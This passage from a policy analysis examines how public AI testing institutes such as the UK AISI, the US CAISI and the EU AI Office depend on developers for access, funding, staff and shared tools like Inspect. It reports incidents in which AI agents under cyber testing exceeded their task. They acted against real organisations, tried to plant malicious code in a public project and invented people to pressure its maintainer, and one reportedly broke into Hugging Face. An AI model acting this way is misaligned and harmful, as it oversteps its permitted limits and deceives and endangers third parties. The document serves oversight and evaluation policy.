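AISI has to ask the same few companies for access to each new model. If it publishes a harsh report on one model, the company might provide the next one late or with its safeguards on. Even without a threat, AISI's staff know they depend on developers for access, so they might choose a less embarrassing test, soften a sentence, or hold back a result until the developer has fixed the fault. Readers would not know this had happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that relies on non-public information.

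The British government wants more from these companies than access to their models. The memorandum that promises AISI access to Google's models also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer, a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum, and automated research laboratories. DSIT says taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for contracts. Even so, a minister who hopes to get a laboratory has some reason to prefer that AISI not publicize problems with Google's models.

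Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, asked William Isaac, who directs responsibility work at the company, about AISI's objectivity. Isaac replied that the research agreement was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI and concerned future questions rather than present models. He added that it involved no payment and that the researchers would publish their results. Kahn points out that this did not directly answer the question. Separate agreements are a weak safeguard if the same people at AISI have to maintain both.

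AISI's conduct over Claude Mythos 5 is the best evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish findings that reflect badly on it. AISI had given the model a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. An outsider testing a public model with its safeguards on could not have run the same experiment. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August, although it needs Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic then investigated the model's behaviour and published its own assessment in October, at the same time as a further report from AISI.

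This case is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was then its standard practice but no longer is, so the incident embarrassed the institute as well as the developer. The people affected might also have made it public themselves. A finding that hurt only the developer, and that nobody else knew about, would be a better test of AISI's willingness to publish.

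Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about five weeks after that report. The White House's request is a better explanation than retaliation for the report, and the coordinated publications in October do not suggest a quarrel.

The objection is more worrying for CAISI, which had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, by October 2026. The Trump administration had given the US AI Safety Institute the name CAISI in June 2025. In NIST's list of the centre's updates, every evaluation of a named model since then concerns a Chinese one, and the last joint evaluation before a release took place before the June 2025 renaming. The list therefore includes no recent public evaluation of an unreleased American model, though there are possible innocent explanations. Most of the Chinese models were open-weight and easy to test, competition with China is one of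 the centre's areas of focus, and results on American models may be classified.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, said that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. The centre either did not stop completely or later resumed, since NIST's list also includes guidance under the new name and an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that month. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent.

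Three of the American centre's senior officials are to report to two White House officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). One of the two is the National Cyber Director, whose office asked developers to keep new models from AISI. A developer unhappy with one of the centre's findings could therefore appeal fairly directly to someone able to act on it, though there is no evidence that any developer has done so.

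An institute could reduce the suspicion with little effort by promising in advance to publish the same short table for every model it tests, and to list any model that a developer withheld. Readers could then learn something from a model's absence. At present, when an institute publishes nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether the institute found nothing, found something and didn't report it, or never received the model.

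### Ways to depend less on goodwill

Apollo Research has argued for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the developer's offices. They could see models that the company uses only internally, follow a model through training, and ask the engineers about odd results. They would also not have to fit all their work into the last weeks before a launch. However, evaluators who work alongside developers for a year may begin to think like them, and the company would have another way to punish unfavorable findings, by revoking their office access. Someone other than the developer would need to pay the evaluators, and they would need a written right to report what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests cooling-off periods for people moving between audit work and the industry, which would help here too.

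The same paper, from January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far an audit can be trusted. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2 they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Its many authors include staff of METR and Apollo, which would probably get more work under such a scheme, but the labels would be useful whoever did the auditing. A regulator given an AISI score marked "level 1" would know that the developer had chosen much of what AISI saw.

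Software might reduce the risk of sharing models and tests. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without receiving a copy of it. Software of this general kind could run a secret test on a secret model inside a sealed computer that neither side can read, and release only the score. The developer would not see the test, and the institute could not leak the model's weights. But the developer would still have to agree to the test, and the institute would need some proof that the model being tested was the one the developer meant to sell. If only the score were released, nobody could read the transcripts, which is how testers find most cheating.

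Only legislation would remove the need for consent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Testers could examine the model in-house during that time, which is two to three times as long as the Code's four weeks. An American law would presumably give these powers to American bodies, so AISI would still need developers' consent.

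## Money, staff and secure infrastructure

The second half of the fifth premise is that public testers can keep up without the developers' money. Even with access to every model, they could do little testing without money for skilled staff, computing power and somewhere safe to run dangerous tests. AISI is the best case for the premise because it is unusually well funded.

### What the institutes have to spend

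In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute for the 2024 fiscal year. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the British one was start-up money not tied to a single year, but the gap was clearly large. *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), an October article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on a Bloomberg story, called AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. AISI's technical team has grown from about 30 people in May 2024 to more than 100.

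AISI is also due to get an additional £120 million in the October 2026 budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. The standards could include a public reference procedure, though EconoTimes gives no separate figure for them.

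Neither report says how many years the £120 million covers. The same package gives a new AI Economics Institute £23 million over three years, so AISI's money may also have to cover several years. If half of AISI's money went on staff and each engineer cost £150,000 a year, that half would pay for 400 engineers for one year, or about 130 for three.

The AI Office is short of testers. In July 2025 the chairs of the EU Code of Practice urged the Commission to give the office a safety unit of 100 people. Christoph still described the unit as small in 2026. The office has put some evaluation work out to tender. This eases the shortage, but the contractors will gain much of the experience.

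Developers do not usually publish what they spend on testing, so outsiders cannot make a proper comparison. For a sense of scale, OpenAI has promised a single British laboratory £100 million in computing and model credits, nearly as much as AISI's whole increase.

### Why testing costs more each year

AISI has never had enough staff to test everything. It said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early account of its methods, that it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models. It therefore has to choose which models to test, and each test now takes more work than it did then.

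Testing an AI model can take more computing power than a university can easily pay for. AISI (2026), working with the security company Irregular, found that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in hacking. Ten attempts at the hacking test "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $3 per million tokens, this would cost $3,000 for one model with one scaffold. AISI can easily afford that, but a university that wanted to try five scaffolds on six models would need $90,000 for this test alone.

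Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reported that accurate security benchmarks were becoming prohibitively expensive to build, and that testers often had to share one capped connection to the model. More funding does not remove such a cap. Suppose four teams share a connection that handles a million tokens a minute. Each team gets 250,000, so a billion-token test takes 4,000 minutes, or nearly three days. A team with five days of access could run that test once, with little time left to investigate an odd result.

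Human experts are expensive too. If AISI's next suite includes tasks that take an expert 70 hours, and three experts attempt each one at £100 an hour, the human baseline costs £21,000 per task. Twenty tasks would cost £420,000, excluding design costs. AISI can afford this, but the experts may be too busy defending real networks, and spending more would not quickly increase their number.

### Hiring from the companies it tests

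The chairs of the EU Code cited AISI as an example of how a government can recruit from leading AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, for example, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. AISI offered competitive pay, approached candidates directly and hired them fast. All three practices differ from ordinary government recruitment, where fixed pay scales and slow hiring tend to put off candidates who already have another offer.

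Such recruits bring knowledge that outsiders find hard to get, especially about elicitation. Someone who has spent three years tuning scaffolds inside a laboratory knows of many failed methods that nobody wrote up. But recruits may also bring the laboratory's idea of a good test. If most of AISI's senior testers trained at three companies, AISI's judgement of the state of the art will partly reflect those companies' views, even if no one at AISI wants to please a former employer.

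Individual departures are easier to find than an overall turnover rate. The most senior recent one is that of Leung, who stepped back at the end of September, for personal reasons, from her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) had quoted her as worrying about how fast the technology was moving compared with governments. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. AISI therefore keeps her advice, but it lost her full-time technical leadership while it was finishing urgent repairs to its test systems.

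Some people leave AISI and keep working on its tools. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact hired a technical lead for Inspect Evals who had spent 20 months as a research engineer on AISI's cyber and autonomous systems team. The public lost little by this move, since AISI uses Inspect Evals and the engineer brought inside knowledge of what testers need. Another engineer was to work on Inspect Evals for four to eight hours a week while doing contract work for Anthropic. This would also bring useful inside knowledge to the project, but someone else should review any test that Anthropic wrote or that its models do badly on.

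Secret tests pose a particular problem when AISI staff leave to join a developer. An engineer who built a private cyber range will still know its flaws after joining a company whose models the range will measure. AISI could replace a few short puzzles after each departure, but it could hardly rebuild a 32-step simulated network each time. It would have to rely on the engineer's duty of confidence and on the new employer not asking about the range.

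The government and the companies also have links above the level of AISI's staff. The Star traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official letter on the appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, records that as Prime Minister he had made numerous decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. There is no sign that the appointment has influenced any AISI test, but it may matter to someone deciding how far to trust the government's judgement of Anthropic's models.

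### Who keeps the shared tools running

Meridian Labs maintains Inspect jointly with AISI and also maintains Scout and Petri, so several tools that public testers rely on now depend on one small group of people. Inspect's frequent updates alone require a lot of work from them.

Inspect Evals has had far less secure support. AISI had paid Arcadia Impact to manage the collection since January 2025, and by that autumn Arcadia put the total value of its work at about £110,000. For September to November, Arcadia asked AISI to fund three full-time-equivalent staff instead of 1.5. It expected a £53,000 contract, enough for only 1.2 staff, because AISI's budget was tight and the sum now had to include VAT.

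Arcadia aimed to answer bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering, presumably per week, to do so more than 80 per cent of the time, but it was on course to have fewer than 45. It warned that without more money it might have to stop almost all reviews and bug fixes, or cut the management that dealt with users and funders.

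Arcadia therefore appealed for $50,000 on Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects, and got it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, were among those who decided on the grants. They were distributing donors' money, not their employers'. Hobbhahn thought a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over. It is strange that Arcadia had to ask charitable donors for the money to fix bugs on time in a collection used by the testing institutes of two governments.

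With the donation, Arcadia expected to have £90,000 for the three months, equivalent to £360,000 a year. That is 0.3 per cent of the £120 million that AISI was promised a year later. The 2025 shortage was therefore mostly a matter of priorities, and AISI or the AI Office could end any similar one at little cost.

Generality Labs, which now runs Inspect Evals, has reduced its maintenance work by moving new tests to the register and letting only approved contributors change the older ones. This makes it easier for a small team to keep up. But many of the people who might have repaired an old test no longer can, and a new test may go unmaintained if its author takes another job.

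What would happen if AISI's support ended differs from tool to tool:

| Tool | Who looks after it | Likely result if AISI's support ended |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI and Meridian Labs | Meridian could continue if it found other income, and large users could repair their own copies |
| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs and approved contributors | The tests would remain online, but some would break as other software changed |
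| Kubernetes sandbox | AISI | Each user would have to maintain its own version |
| Private cyber ranges | AISI, with contractors | Nobody else could run them unless AISI handed them over |

If a new government closed AISI, Inspect would probably survive because its licence lets anyone continue the work, and METR, Apollo and CAISI all have strong reasons to do so. But if each maintained its own copy, the copies would slowly diverge, and a reference standard needs one organisation to decide which version counts. The private ranges are the most fragile, since closing AISI could leave nobody able to repeat its best-known measurements.

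This half of the fifth premise holds for a minimum standard. A handful of engineers can maintain a fixed procedure and a modest set of tests, and almost any government could pay them without money from AI developers.

### Company credits for a British laboratory

The British government has accepted help from developers for its new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in "government funding and company commitments" on 24 October. The government is providing £100 million. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI is to contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, plus trusted access to relevant models. Anthropic is to contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

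Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. This matters for independence because the laboratory could spend a cash grant on any company's models, or on computers for running open-weight ones, but it can spend credits only with the company that issued them. Providing £100 million in credits also probably costs a developer well under £100 million, since that figure is presumably based on the prices it charges customers.

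The laboratory is separate from AISI, and its stated job is to use AI to detect and track biological threats, not to judge whether OpenAI's models are safe. The arrangement is sensible for detecting and tracking threats because the laboratory needs good models and the companies have them. Trusted access may also let its scientists ask legitimate questions about pathogens that a public version of the model would refuse to answer.

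The arrangement would look worse if the laboratory began to test its donors' models. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for credible outside testing. Developers should not own or govern the testers, have other significant commercial business with them, or make payments that depend on their findings. The testers should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The laboratory would meet the ownership condition, and there is no sign that the credits depend on its findings. But a tester that relied on two companies for up to two thirds of its resources would have a conflict to disclose, whether or not a donation counts as "commercial business".

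AISI also faces an indirect risk. The laboratory might build its system for detecting outbreaks around one company's model, and AISI might then find that the next version gives dangerous help with pathogens. If AISI published the result, ministers might have to restrict a product that another part of government depends on. Replacing all the credits with public money would cost up to £200 million, twice the government's own contribution. The government could reduce the risk by getting the companies to promise in writing to continue the credits whatever AISI publishes, and by ensuring that the laboratory's systems also work with other models.

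Developers have a more direct link with AISI through its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers. This money pays for research, not AISI's tests, so AISI can still claim that developers do not fund its evaluations. The claim would be easier to check if AISI published a yearly list of everything it received from each developer, including free model use, alongside the models it had tested.

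### The July 2026 incident

Money and staff are not much use if the tests are unsafe. In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, records 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

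AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. A university group without a security team might have learned about the incident only when an outsider complained. However, AISI had not set up monitoring to watch the agents during the test, and its general network monitoring caught the incident only after some of the actions had happened.

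The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had a warning on 24 July, the day before the actions in its tests began, when Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing the previous week.

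The exercise's instructions were wrong in some runs, which made things worse because the agent concluded that it could not solve the problem without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

The incident also affected the quality of the measurement. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts online, and later agents found and used them. The usual formula for a score's margin of error assumes that runs are independent. If one agent can leave help for the next, ten runs provide less information than ten independent runs would, and the later scores may be too high. A tester should check that nothing from one run is available in the next, on the internet as well as on the tester's own machines.

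AISI suspended its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it had made all three and could restart most of its evaluations:

- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify giving an agent access to the internet, and the cyber ranges have finer controls on what an agent can reach.
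- **Live monitoring.** AISI introduced systems designed to flag or block actions outside the task while a test is still running.
- **Test design.** AISI reviewed its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit. It also planned extra checks that each task is correctly described and that a permitted solution exists.

These changes are sensible, but they make new scores harder to compare with old ones, because an agent with restricted internet access is doing a different task from one that could search the whole internet. AISI could measure the difference by running a few open-weight models under both the old and new rules, perhaps with a recorded copy of the relevant websites in place of the open internet. It also planned to have METR review the incident independently, which is a good precedent for an institute that asks to inspect other organisations.

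The repairs took about two months and occupied several of AISI's teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about a third in two months. The suspension also overlapped with the period in September when Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. Even if AISI had received that model on time, it could not have run the riskiest tests on it.

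Smaller institutes would find a similar incident much harder to handle. They can copy AISI's Engineering Playbook, but it does not provide staff to watch agents at night or a national security agency to help with repairs. Several countries might do better to share one secure test site and send staff to it, as physicists do with particle accelerators. They would have to agree on who could see the results, and a failure there would stop testing for all of them.

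### Keeping pace with automated development

On 29 November AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and its four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) appeared on the government's website the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes passages from it. AISI is "highly uncertain" but believes that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, partly because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The quoted passages are about AI systems rather than AISI's own budget or staff, but they have consequences for both.

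If developers speed up in this way, AISI cannot keep pace just by hiring. It will have to automate much of its work, such as writing tasks, improving scaffolds and reading transcripts. It has begun to, but its demonstration of Transect relied on one of Anthropic's models. An institute that automates with the best closed models depends on developers for its testing tools as well as for the models it tests. It could use open-weight models instead, but those are some months behind.

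AISI can probably pay for its own work at the frontier. It is shorter of secure places to run tests, and of people who can build hard ones, than it is of money. The two-month suspension showed how quickly a problem with staff or secure infrastructure can stop the work.

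## How the law could recognise public tooling

The case for public tools also depends on regulators and courts treating them as evidence of the state of the art. Neither the EU AI Act nor its Code of Practice names Inspect, so any recognition would have to be indirect. There are five main routes, and a tool could be recognised through several at once.

| Route | Force | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|
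| Evidence in a dispute | Persuasive only, since the regulator or court weighs it against other evidence | The provider, with its own tests and experts |
| Regulator guidance | Not binding, but regulators tend to follow their own guidance | A provider that can show its method is as good |
| Formal technical standard | Voluntary, but following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance | Members of the drafting committee, then EU governments and the European Parliament |
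| Procurement terms | Binding on whoever signs the contract | Bidders, who can also walk away |
| Direct testing by the regulator | Can lead to orders and fines | The provider, in the EU courts |

### Evidence in a dispute

The Code already gives public tools a small role. Signatories' evaluations must be reproducible, and the glossary in the European Commission's text gives examples of how to show this. Independent testers can repeat the evaluation, or the provider can securely give the AI Office its data, code and elicitation techniques. A third is using "publicly available APIs" (interfaces through which one program calls another), "technical model evaluation standards, and tools". A provider that runs its tests in Inspect can therefore cite this as evidence that they are reproducible.

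This evidence doesn't prove much. The glossary lists it only as something that "may" show reproducibility, so the AI Office can still reject it. Reproducibility is also only one part of the rigour that the Code requires. A provider that ran the forty hacking machines in Inspect with a poor scaffold would get a reproducible score that badly understated what its model could do.

A public procedure is probably more useful to the AI Office than to the provider. Signatories to the Code must justify their choice of method on request. Their report on each model must also explain how they elicited its abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an open-weight model does much worse in the provider's setup than under the public procedure, an official can ask about that difference. The provider could reply that its setup works better on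 its own models, but it would need results to support that. The Code also allows alternatives, recognising that more efficient methods with equal or better safety outcomes can advance the state of the art.

New public methods can also require providers to revisit earlier decisions. Signatories must update a model's report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for its safety. The Code's examples include a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation methods. If a university published a scaffold that doubled an older model's score on the forty machines, a provider would at least have to consider whether its conclusions about its newest model still held.

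In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a product liability case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a defence for producers whose products had defects that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not reveal. The court held that the relevant knowledge was the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the industry's usual practice. A free program with public documentation is about as accessible as technical knowledge can be. The case is only an analogy, because the AI Act has different wording and a different purpose.

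American negligence law has a similar precedent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugboat companies did not then supply radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt available equipment.

A court may also limit what a tool can decide. In *State v. Loomis*, which Rost describes, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method of COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The court let judges consult the score, but it required written warnings about the program's limitations and did not allow the score to determine a sentence. Both sides in a dispute could examine Inspect's code, so a court would have less reason to worry about the software, but it would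 still have to decide what a score on forty machines implies about attacks on real networks.

### Guidance from regulators and institutes

The AI Office could give a public procedure more weight by publishing a short note, since the Code's signatories have agreed to interpret it in line with the Office's guidance. The note might advise providers to test one open-weight model under the public procedure and report the score next to the one from their own setup. The note would create no new duty, so a provider generally could not ask the EU courts to annul it. A provider could ignore the advice and defend its own method when the AI Office asked.

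In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office sought experts for a workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have. A similar exercise could cover the tests that evaluators use.

Guidance also has to respect proportionality, a core principle of EU law. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises work by staff of the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, who wrote in a personal capacity. They apply the principle to AI evaluations in three steps. They first ask whether a test is suitable, meaning that it is informative enough about a specific risk. They then ask whether it is necessary, meaning that no other test is about as informative but less burdensome. Finally, they weigh the value of the test's information against its burden.

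Public tools matter most for the second step. If a custom hacking exercise costs €400,000 and a public one costs €20,000 and is about as informative, the public one should be chosen. But a provider with an even cheaper test of its own could use the same reasoning to resist running the public one. It would have to show that the two tests were equally informative, and the obvious way to do that is to run both.

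The international network of institutes has come closest to officially endorsing Inspect. Its July guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), names Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of frameworks that reduce the risk of errors in custom code and make results easier to replicate. The network includes the EU and the United States, so support for Inspect extends beyond the British institute that made it.

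However, the guidance is for outside evaluators, not providers, and it isn't binding. It covers existing automated tests, mainly of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and a model's tendencies, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Its formal scope therefore excludes the forty hacking machines and most of the other tests that matter for serious risks. UK AISI reports that the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

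Some of the advice would also make a poor legal rule. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of a test's items to tune the prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final score. With forty machines, that would leave eight to twelve for the score. If a model solved three out of ten, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and explains that the absolute number of items usually matters more, but a regulator might copy the percentages without the explanation.

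The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own advice on 12 October. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) says the advice addresses gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to impose requirements.

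The EU Code defines best practice by what providers accept, so AISI's advice would become best practice in the EU only once the providers agreed with it. Working closely with them makes agreement more likely, but it also gives them more chances to weaken the advice first. AISI's methods could still count as state of the art without the providers' approval.

### Formal standards

A harmonised standard would give providers the most legal certainty. Under Article 55, a provider that follows one is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Companies, researchers and national standards bodies can debate the draft. After publication, an EU government or the European Parliament can object formally.

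The EU's standards work began with a different part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on these systems. Those standards may help with record-keeping, for example, but they were not meant to specify how to test a frontier model for hacking ability. Under the Code, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. NIST's proposed text on AI testing could eventually become one of those standards.

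Public institutes could help develop international standards as well as supply software. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are well placed to do this because they have technical staff, a mandate to work internationally and the ability to bring national experts together. It considers three possible groups: the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, a group that includes both the United States and China, and a globally inclusive one. A standard from a broader group would be harder to dismiss as one bloc's preference, but would probably take longer to agree on.

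A formal standard could require providers to record the exact software version, document the procedure and check their setup on an open-weight model with a published reference score. It should not adopt a particular version of Inspect, which had eleven releases in October 2026 alone, because a standard takes years to revise. The AI Office could then name the current reference procedure and replace it without revising the standard.

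### Procurement and the face recognition precedent

A customer can require a test without waiting for legislation. A health service buying an AI agent could require suppliers to run the forty machines in a named version of Inspect and hand over the logs. Bidders can challenge a term that unfairly favours a rival, and a developer that objects to the test can choose not to bid.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a version of this for Britain, in which AISI would help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI used in critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms that met them. RAND has outlined a related American model for AI security, in which a government programme authorises developers for federal use.

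NIST's face recognition tests show that a government test can become a common reference mainly because customers care about it. NIST has run comparative tests of commercial face recognition since 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images they have not seen and publishes the results under their names. The software can wrongly match photographs of different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person. NIST fixes the rate of the first error and compares products on the second, so a developer cannot improve its ranking just by setting its software to declare matches more readily.

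Participation is voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to take part because buyers consult the results. NIST has also used the tests to report problems that vendors would not want to publicise. In 2019 it examined 189 algorithms and found that many produced more false matches for some demographic groups than for others, in some cases 10 to 100 times more.

The precedent is encouraging, but face recognition is easier to test than dangerous abilities. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, but testers disagree about what hacking ability is. Face recognition developers also give NIST software that it can run on its own computers. Developers of closed frontier models rarely share the weights, so a public institute could not easily run a similar programme without their continuing cooperation.

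### Direct testing by the AI Office

The AI Office can settle the question of method most directly by testing a model itself, using Article 92 powers that it has been able to exercise since 2 August 2026. If it finds a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability. The provider can challenge any fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Providers would soon prepare for whichever tests the AI Office used, so its choice of tests could matter more than any formal endorsement.

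The AI Office has put much of the preparation out to tender, with a budget of €9.08 million. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* technical assistance tender, divides the work into six lots. Five deal with particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and accidents
- cyber offence
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks

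For each of these, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and set thresholds. It builds new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission and fits existing public ones into the same framework. It writes a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with the new tests. The AI Office can also order more complex work, such as studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous.

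An even split of the budget would give each lot about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years. That would pay for a few specialists, but probably not for large simulated networks that need replacing every year.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists its partners as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors will help with threat modelling, weapons expertise and evaluation engineering. Over three years the group will supply threat models and benchmarks and assess frontier models. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Because there are so few qualified testers, the Commission will need to check that none of them also works for a provider whose model they are testing.

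The reference procedure is the part of the tender most relevant to public tooling. It could not serve as a reference if the AI Office kept everything secret, but the Office could publish the procedure and template while keeping the tasks private. Providers would then know how the Office planned to test them without learning the answers. The Office could also let them submit an open-weight model's results for comparison.

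The sixth lot is for an "agentic evaluation interface", which includes software, cloud support and methods for running complex tests of AI agents. The tender notice doesn't specify a framework. Inspect already does much of this job, and its licence would let any contractor build on it. The AI Office has also taken part in joint hacking tests that used concepts from Inspect. A contractor that used Inspect could easily import the many public tests written for it. One that wrote a separate program would need to show that it gave similar scores to Inspect, much as METR compared scores when it moved from Vivaria to Inspect.

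### Legislation in Britain and the United States

Britain has no law that gives AISI's tests legal force. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, found that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including no statutory powers for model access, no independent verification of safety claims and no defined risk thresholds. The committee can only make recommendations to the government. If Parliament gave AISI access to models but set no thresholds, AISI could report a worrying score and the company could still decide that the risk was acceptable.

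American states have gone further. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. A public procedure could help with that verification. Singer and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, which suggests that the state is not yet well equipped to check those claims.

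Federal testing is voluntary. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the government was negotiating standards for releasing advanced models, building on an executive order from June. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating them. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the framework document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it.

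The sixth premise therefore depends mostly on the AI Office. Without any new law, the Office could use a public procedure to question a provider, recommend such a procedure in guidance, or include it in its own tests. But nothing in the Act or the Code obliges it to do so.

### Whether a foreign tool can be legitimate

A European company could reasonably object to being judged by a test written by the British government. EU citizens cannot vote out the ministers responsible for AISI, and those ministers have their own industry to promote. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that wide adoption of Inspect would give British testing firms "a distinct advantage". Rost's criteria for legitimate oversight include public reasons that the people bound by a decision could accept, and a practical way for them to challenge it. If a scoring rule were changed in London, European providers would have neither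 such reasons nor a way to challenge the change.

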